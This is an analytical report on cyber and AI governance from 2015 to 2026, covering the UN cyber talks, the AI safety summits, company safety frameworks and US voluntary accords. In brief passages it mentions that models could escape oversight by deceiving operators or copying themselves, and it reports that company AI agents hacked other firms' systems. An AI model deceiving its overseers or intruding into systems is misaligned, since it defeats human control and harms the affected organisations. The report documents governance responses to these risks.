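In November 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative said that China was still hacking American companies for commercial secrets. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men over a hacking campaign that it said had lasted from 2006 to 2018, and alleged that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. American officials called the hacking a violation of the 2015 commitment, and the Chinese government denied the charges.

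The Trade Representative's findings supported the Trump administration's case for tariffs on Chinese goods, so the office was not a neutral judge. The indictment is stronger evidence because it describes specific intrusions, but it does not show whether the total number of intrusions rose or fell. The officers charged in 2014 belonged to the army, while the men charged in 2018 allegedly worked with a civilian intelligence agency. Reform may therefore have moved some commercial spying from the army to more careful hackers, which would reconcile FireEye's figures with the later accusations.

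### The dialogue lapses and the UN talks continue

The ministers met in December 2015 and twice in 2016. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced their meetings with a dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which took place that October but did not become regular. The arrangement had depended on two presidents who wanted a stable relationship, and it had no staff or membership to keep it going.

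In June 2017, the next UN expert group ended without a report because its members could not agree on how to describe the way self-defence and the law of armed conflict apply to cyber operations. The 2015 group had obscured this dispute without resolving it. Its rapporteur, James Lewis, called the passage on international law "workaround language", as Just Security reported at the time.

The General Assembly responded by creating both a working group open to all UN members, which Russia had proposed, and another expert group, which the United States had proposed. Both groups agreed on reports in 2021, and a second working group then took over. On 11 July 2025 it adopted by consensus its final report, which Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, describes as the result of four years of effort. The report established the first permanent UN body on the subject, the Global Mechanism.

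The UN talks outlasted the bilateral dialogue partly because they required less of their members. A government could attend every session, endorse voluntary norms and go on hacking. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* argues that state behaviour has not meaningfully changed despite decades of consensus documents. That claim is too sweeping, since most operations are secret, but the UN talks have no measured result comparable to the decline that followed the American indictments.

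### The Global Mechanism in 2026

The UN's Global Mechanism gives governments a permanent place to discuss threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with weak defences. According to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*, it will hold a yearly plenary and a review conference every five years. It has two thematic groups, one for substantive problems and one for helping countries strengthen their defences. It can recommend new norms if its members agree, but it cannot investigate an attack, rule on who was responsible or penalise a government. Global Partners Digital (2026) warns that progress will be slow if members treat consensus as unanimity.

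The mechanism's first meeting, on 30 and 31 March 2026, elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair. It ended without agreement on the agenda for later sessions or on who would help run the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. The first full plenary went ahead from 20 to 24 July. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* reports that Russia and several other countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States and most Western governments wanted the rules to remain voluntary.

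Governments also disagreed about who else could attend. Companies, researchers and civil society groups may apply, but any one state can exclude an applicant by objecting, without giving a reason. In *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) count 50 exclusions among 92 applicants and attribute 43 of them to Russia. Russia said that some of the groups had made politicised judgements, and European governments blocked several Russian applicants in turn. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the thematic groups' first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026. These meetings are supposed to address practical security problems, which many of the excluded organisations work on every day.

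## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Companies had little access to the UN's cyber talks but were essential to the AI summits from the start. Governments held four of these summits between November 2023 and February 2026, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. Twenty-eight countries backed the main text of the first summit and 90 backed that of the fourth, but governments went from warning of catastrophic harm to leaving out the word "risk". Twenty AI companies made the most concrete promise, which was to publish safety frameworks, and twelve of them had done so by late 2025. Much of the safety agenda had gone by February 2025, before the United States and China had a regular dialogue on AI, so a bargain between the two probably does not explain its decline.

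### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The first summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023, dealt with "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. It was a closed event, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

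The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to study the risks together, develop national policies on them, support a network of safety researchers and meet again in 2024. They set no limits on any model, and each country could choose its own approach. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) dates the agreement to the opening day, so diplomats had probably settled the wording before the ministers arrived.

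Some of the more lasting results came outside the declaration. In a statement to Parliament, the UK government listed a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a new AI Safety Institute, a public body to test models. In the months before the summit, the government had also pressed leading companies to publish their safety policies.

Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their systems before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the British institute pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

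### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement on the second. The texts are in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign the ministers' statement. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

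*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China signed neither text but did not rule out taking part in later summits. The leaders' call to "protect and promote democratic values" would have been awkward for Beijing, but it can explain only part of China's absence because the ministers' statement does not include it.

The ministers' statement was more specific about danger than any other summit text. The ministers said a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help people build chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission. They planned to set thresholds for severe risk with companies and researchers, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. They also gave innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety, which was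 the first step away from Bletchley's narrower agenda.

On the opening day the UK government announced that it and South Korea had obtained safety commitments from sixteen companies, including firms from the United States, China and the Middle East. Four more companies signed later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies agreed to assess severe risks and set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable. They agreed not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. They also promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the summit in France, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

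The leaders only "note" these commitments in their declaration. The two host governments and the companies had apparently settled the text between themselves, and the other governments at the summit changed nothing in it. That counts against the forum under the displacement test, but the Seoul summit did give the companies an occasion to sign, with the Paris summit as a deadline.

### What the companies delivered

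Twelve of the twenty signatories had issued a framework by late 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had not: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI of China, Inflection AI of the United States, Mistral AI of France, and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. It lists the other two separately, because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight defaulters, presumably including IBM and Samsung.

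The twelve companies do far more of the frontier development than their number suggests, since they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. However, none of the Chinese signatories had published anything.

METR records only that a framework exists and does not endorse its contents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the contents of all twelve. They used 65 weighted criteria for how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and compared the frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues say may be natural in such a young field. They also found many promises too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

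The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also rated the companies and concluded that they fell short. But it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

Some of the companies wrote frameworks without a summit to prompt them. METR dates the first ones to September 2023, two months before Bletchley, and the commitments drew on those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For these three companies, the summits at most made an existing practice harder to drop. The evidence that the summits had an effect is better for companies that published later. Cohere dated its framework February 2025, the month of the deadline, and Amazon and G42 also published theirs that year, according to the references in the *International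 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The timing suggests that the deadline mattered, though these companies might have copied their competitors anyway. Lawmakers have since begun to write such frameworks into reporting requirements, so the voluntary commitments made in Seoul may have prepared the way for binding rules.

### Paris, February 2025

France and India chaired the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, and participants came from more than 100 countries. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories of the summit's statement. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64, perhaps because others joined later. China signed this time, but the United States and Britain did not.

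The signatories' priorities were access to AI, competition, jobs, energy use, ethics and trust. They reaffirmed plans for a scientific panel and a global dialogue at the UN. They praised the first two summits' work on safety, "note[d]" the voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing the risks to reliable information. They published no thresholds for severe risks, although ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals by this summit. The companies' own deadline fell at the same summit, and the statement does not list which companies had met it.

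The British government objected that the text lacked practical detail and contained too little about global governance. A spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. The US government did not immediately explain its refusal. Vice President J.D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in his Paris speech, but the statement contained little about safety.

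A more likely reason appears in a speech that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, gave a year later. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) complained of "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity". The Paris signatories had promised environmentally sustainable AI and called for attention to gender equality, though Kratsios did not mention their statement.

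### New Delhi, February 2026

India opened the fourth summit to about 300,000 people, and Brookings calls it more of a trade show than a policy conference. Its declaration appeared late on Saturday 21 February, a day after most people expected it, according to Fortune (2026).

Counts of endorsements vary because governments kept joining. India's IT ministry counted 88 countries and organisations on 21 February and 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers. The fullest official list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, for a total of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes the United States,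 China, Britain and Russia, but not Nigeria or Türkiye, which had backed the Bletchley Declaration.

| Text | Official list | United States | China | Britain | On severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible "catastrophic" harm |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 countries, EU | Yes | No | Yes | "Broad range" of risks |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries, EU | Yes | No | Yes | Dangerous abilities named, thresholds planned |
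| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | Earlier commitments noted |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, EU, UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

The New Delhi endorsers took on almost no obligations. They "take note" of several initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a collection of tools for making systems trustworthy. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety" or "risk", although the endorsers recognise the importance of "security".

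Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had told the summit on 20 February that "we totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI governance must be local, and urged governments not to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or required them to give up their independence. The United States endorsed the declaration a day later. Brookings takes this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. But the endorsement required nothing of the United States, so it is weak evidence of a change in policy.

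The delegation was more interested in selling American technology. Kratsios announced new financing for developing countries that import American AI, a programme to work with other countries' leading AI companies, and a corps of volunteers to help governments use the products. He hoped partners' pursuit of their own AI systems would become "an occasion for bilateral diplomacy". The summit gave the American government an audience for those deals, but Washington and each buyer would settle the terms between themselves.

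### Why the agenda moved

Kratsios argued that regulation based on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said governments had abandoned out of fear. Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. According to Brookings, they worried that cost, regulation or systems designed for other people's needs would exclude them from AI's benefits.

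The two groups agreed that AI should spread, but not necessarily on who should control it. The United States wanted other countries to build on American chips and models. Fortune reported that many people at the summit hoped to keep the benefits from going mainly to a handful of American and Chinese companies.

The argument for keeping safety first is that delay could do harm. At Bletchley, governments said that understanding the risks was urgent because the technology was changing so quickly. The UN's scientific panel argued in July 2026 that conclusive evidence of a danger may arrive too late to act on. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the systems lagged behind. But the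 panel also argued that countries need skills and infrastructure, as well as access to AI, to influence the technology, which supports the developing countries' case for putting investment on the agenda.

The change began before the Trump administration, which accelerated it. Ministers had already put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety in Seoul, where the Biden administration signed both texts. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that delegations had the Paris text on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, so Vance's speech cannot have shaped it. The drafters also kept the language on sustainability and equality that the new administration disliked.

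A better explanation is that the summits admitted more governments. Before the UN's first dialogue on AI in 2026, officials collected over 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank help building their own capacity first, and that most of the other groups put safety first. Delegates are therefore likely to talk more about access when a summit grows from 28 countries to 90, whoever is US president.

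American pressure may have mattered more in New Delhi. The declaration omits climate, gender equality and the UN panel and dialogue, all of which the Paris signatories had included or alluded to. By refusing to sign in Paris, the United States had shown that it was willing to stay out, and India had an obvious interest in getting its signature. But India also wanted a summit about development, and might have chosen much of the same wording anyway.

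### What outlasted the declarations

Bletchley's science report has outlasted the summit's warning of catastrophe. Bengio's team released an interim version for the Seoul summit, and ministers there looked forward to a final one before Paris. Bengio presented the 2026 edition in New Delhi, but the declaration there did not mention it. The *International AI Safety Report*, as it is now called, covers what general-purpose AI can do, the risks, the methods for testing and limiting them, and gaps in the evidence. It gives governments a common account of the science but does not assess whether anyone has kept their promises.

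The network of institutes has also survived, with less emphasis on the word "safety". In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their public testing bodies so they could share methods, data and, where appropriate, information about models. The United States had set up its AI Safety Institute after Bletchley and later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names suit governments that want technical testing without a safety agenda, but they are not evidence that the institutes test less. Brookings found in March 2026 that the American centre was still bringing the network together.

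Bletchley probably did the most to set the agenda. It got the American and Chinese governments to endorse the same warning, gave several countries a reason to create testing institutes, and started the science report. Britain might still have built an institute without a summit, but it is harder to imagine China joining a shared warning so early.

Delegates did little of the drafting at the summits themselves. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft that EU delegations received on 10 February, nine days before the New Delhi gathering. The final text differs from that draft only in small corrections. Private bargaining did not displace the forum here, because a host that circulates drafts to dozens of governments is still running a forum, even by email. The draft was already a "revised" version, and earlier comments may have changed its substance.

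The companies' promises remain the best commitments the summits have secured, and private organisations monitored them publicly. A government that wanted to know which companies had published a framework in 2025 had to rely on groups such as METR, which could not make a company publish or improve one.

### Rival venues

The UN General Assembly decided in 2024 to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, and Bengio chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report, in July 2026, made no policy recommendations because the chairs thought recommendations would politicise its evidence. According to the report, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Computing power is only a rough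 guide to who is decisive, but an agreement on frontier AI without those two countries would leave out most of the activity.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. Kratsios had already accused the dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", but the United States still sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants saw the dialogue as the first real chance for developing countries to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The next AI summit is due in Geneva a month later, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process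 in AI governance* (2026).

China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders later that year. By the end of the 2026 conference in Shanghai, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. The United States has gathered its own partners through Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, which had 24 signatories after a meeting in June 2026. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement there supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

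These rivals cannot explain the change in Paris, since none of them had begun work by then, but they give governments more choice about where to take a proposal. A government that wants universal membership can go to the UN, and one that wants American technology can deal with Washington directly.

### Did a private bargain displace the summits?

The order of events is the main evidence against the idea that bargaining between the United States and China displaced the summits. The thresholds planned in Seoul were missing from the Paris statement in February 2025, and the word "risk" had disappeared by the New Delhi summit a year later. The two countries had no bargain at the time that could have taken over these subjects. Their officials had met to discuss AI in May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, but did not agree on a text, and the two governments announced a dialogue on AI only in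 September 2026.

China and the United States may still have weakened the summits by refusing to negotiate seriously there. China did not sign the Seoul texts, and the United States did not sign the Paris one. They signed together only at Bletchley and New Delhi, where the texts required little of either. But a government can refuse to cooperate in a forum without planning a private deal. Washington opposed international rules on AI in general, and its objections applied as much to a bargain with China as to a summit declaration.

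There is a stronger case that agreements between governments and companies displaced the summits, at least on testing. After the trouble over access that followed Bletchley, the American institute reached separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Each company could give the institute access to its unreleased models, which a summit declaration could not do. The summits had helped to create the institutes that negotiated for access, and so helped prepare the private agreements that replaced summits in this area.

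## Bargains between the US government and AI companies, 2023–2026

Most of what the US government did about AI safety between 2023 and 2026 depended on the companies' consent, including the testing agreements that followed the summits. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and in September 2026 six signed a one-page accord that the head of one of them had reportedly drafted. Congress held nine forums on AI in late 2023 but passed no general law on AI safety. California and New York did, and California's laws resemble the 2023 commitments in several places. The private bargains did not stop the states from legislating, and they probably supplied some of the laws' content.

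### Why a few companies are decisive

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, on computers that the developer controls. It also holds the training records and the results of internal tests, and it employs many of the people who know how to look for dangerous abilities. By the end of 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic, out of sixteen companies, had publicly shown that they shared non-public information about their models with the government, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

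A company is decisive in any arrangement that relies on its cooperation, but less so when a legislature or regulator is willing to compel it by law. In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the agency planned to compel executives to testify. The companies' bargaining power therefore depends partly on the government's reluctance to use its legal powers.

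### The commitments of July 2023

The first seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight promises:

- to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons;
- to share information about risks with each other and with governments;
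- to protect unreleased model weights;
- to reward outsiders who report flaws;
- to label AI-generated audio and images;
- to publish what their models can and cannot do;
- to study risks to society;
- to use AI on major social problems.

The first seven companies' commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not cover products the companies already sold. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Under the original threshold, a company behind the leaders might never have had to do anything.

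The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The Biden administration also presented them as an interim step, in a fact sheet that Longterm Wiki reproduces. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments.

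### The Senate's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. At the first, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and other company heads met with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. Later sessions covered jobs, elections, privacy, copyright, national security and catastrophic risk. In total, more than 150 outside experts took part.

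The organisers kept out the press and the public, and senators at the first session had to submit their questions in writing. Senators Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren objected to the secrecy. By Elster's argument, the secrecy could have helped the guests speak candidly, but they had no draft to discuss and nothing to trade.

In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. They left most of the legislation to Senate committees and suggested a long list of subjects for them to consider. The later statute that most clearly overlaps with the roadmap is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The roadmap had supported considering such a law, but Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the bill separately,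 and it might well have passed without the forums.

The White House commitments were two months old when the forums began, and the senators could have turned them into a bill. They did not, and the forums produced no binding text of their own for a private bargain to replace, so the case that private bargaining displaced the forums is weak.

### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and applied them to all sixteen companies. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, using what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

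| Company or group | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| Average of all sixteen | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The study gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure fits the other results. No company met more than two of the three indicators, so even if all five companies that scored above zero had met two, the average across the sixteen would be only 21%.

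A score of zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing about what it did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail. Some high scores are also misleading. The average for labelling audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such products passed automatically.

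In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies about their progress, and six replied. She found progress on testing and watermarking but less on sharing information. Wang and colleagues say her findings largely agree with theirs.

Neither study can show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average and the eight that joined in September scored 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fit the commitments better. The White House had set up no system for checking compliance, so there were no earlier scores to compare these with.

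### An unpublished rulebook

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary government review of the most powerful models before release. On 4 August the administration presented the design at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, who agreed to it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration does not plan to publish the design.

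According to her sources, a developer can hand over a closed model for up to 30 days before launch, and the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some smaller developers feared that customers would prefer models that seemed to have government approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about overregulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

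### The calls for a slowdown

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly called for slower AI development and for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) lists Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis among those who endorsed his call. OpenAI also dropped its opposition to California's safety bills, according to AI Central.

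Other company heads disagreed. 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng* reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejected a pause and that Zuckerberg thought each developer should set its own pace. Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax, and Vice President J.D. Vance warned that companies might be promoting rules they would profit from.

The public was more sympathetic to slowing AI development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 55% of respondents said a slowdown would be good, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026).

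### How the White House accord came about

The accord began at a state dinner for Xi Jinping on 24 September, where Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson and they discussed their concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles that the main companies could accept and sent a draft to other executives before a White House lunch on 29 September.

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported Zuckerberg's role in the pledge, citing an unnamed source. Stan (2026) notes in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Politico then confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting. Two of the five said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch.

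The lunch was private, and reporters named only executives and public officials among the guests. Trump signed the accord with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two Palantir executives attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had been among the first signatories in 2023.

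### What the six companies agreed to

Trump published the text on his social media site. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its terms. Every company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems;
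- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They did not agree to slow down or to let evaluators work inside their offices.

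The accord has no legal force, penalties or deadlines, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor. Desai's (2026) *Schellman CEO* carries the subheading "Who audits the AI auditors?", though Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules.

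A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The law firm Arnold & Porter warns in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that regulators or private parties might sue a signatory for deceptive practices, and that a listed company could face action for misleading investors. Courts and insurers might also come to treat the four layers as ordinary care, even for companies that never signed.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. AI Central had claimed that every signatory already operated all four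 layers. The new dates suggest that at least some did not, or that their existing arrangements fell short of the accord.

### The states that passed laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires them to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, and requires them to disclose its use in decisions such as hiring and promotion.

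| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord | California's 2025 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Internal and external tests | Monitoring in training and use | Assessment under a published framework |
| Model weights | Protection from theft and insiders | No specific promise | Framework must describe protection |
| Outside checks | External testers, rewards for finding flaws | External auditor or evaluator | Company must disclose its use of outside evaluators |
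| Public reporting | Abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests | None | Frameworks and model reports |
| Penalty | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

### Do private bargains pre-empt open lawmaking?

The best evidence that these bargains shape policy comes from the federal government. According to 24h, which relays Politico, Zuckerberg told Trump in August 2026 that he opposed an independent AI regulator modelled on the body that supervises American stockbrokers. A month later he drafted an accord without one. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance, at the unveiling, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But Vance and Trump had opposed stricter rules before the accord was drafted, so it may have been a convenient way to express their policy rather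 than a cause of it.

The states' record counts against the claim. California and New York passed their laws while the 2023 commitments were still in effect, although many of the companies had headquarters or large offices there. The more direct threats to state laws came from the federal government's formal powers and did not rely on voluntary agreements. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

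Debate in Congress also continued after the accord. Chen reports that 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to legislate on AI safety. After Democrats won both houses in November, members of both parties formed a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting her FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the Act. The Republican co-author of the earlier version had not yet accepted the changes.

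### Do they supply its first draft?

California's 2025 AI act contains requirements similar to promises that AI companies had already made. In 2023 the companies promised to protect "unreleased model weights", and the act uses the same phrase for what a safety framework must cover. The act also requires model reports to state intended uses, much as the companies had promised to report appropriate uses. The act's requirement to publish a framework resembles the promise that companies made in Seoul.

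An earlier Californian law, the AI Transparency Act of 2024, matches the companies' 2023 promises even more closely. It requires large providers of generative AI to offer users a tool for checking whether the provider's own system made a particular image, video or audio clip. The companies had promised such tools, also only for their own systems and not for text.

Engineers and researchers used many of the same terms, so the shared wording does not prove that legislators copied it. California's act also had other sources. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Its sponsor had proposed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed before asking a group of experts for advice. The act also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which the White House commitments do not. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and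 Google DeepMind had demanded such protection in an open letter in June 2024.

Legislators also had to add most of what makes a promise enforceable. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to each kind of company and publicly verifiable. California partly did this by requiring companies to publish frameworks and banning materially false statements about compliance with them.

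AI Central argues that a law based on the 2026 accord would favour the signatories, because they already have the staff and committees that smaller rivals would need to build. The burden on rivals would depend on which companies the law covered. California applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares most small firms. The accord has no such limit. It demands that "every company" training and deploying frontier models adopt all four layers, so a law that copied this demand would be much harder on small developers.

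## Military AI: the Geneva weapons talks, the REAIM summits and the leaders' statements

Governments negotiate over autonomous weapons in Geneva under a treaty with 128 parties, any of which can block a decision. In September 2026 they agreed on what such a weapon is, but in November they put off deciding whether any rules would be binding. The separate REAIM summits on military AI produced broader principles, but only 35 countries endorsed them at the latest summit. American and Chinese leaders also made two short statements. The first, in Lima in 2024, settled a narrow question about nuclear weapons, using wording that American officials had promoted in several forums. The evidence for the second, in Shenzhen in 2026, is mainly a television interview with the US Treasury secretary.

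### A definition by consensus

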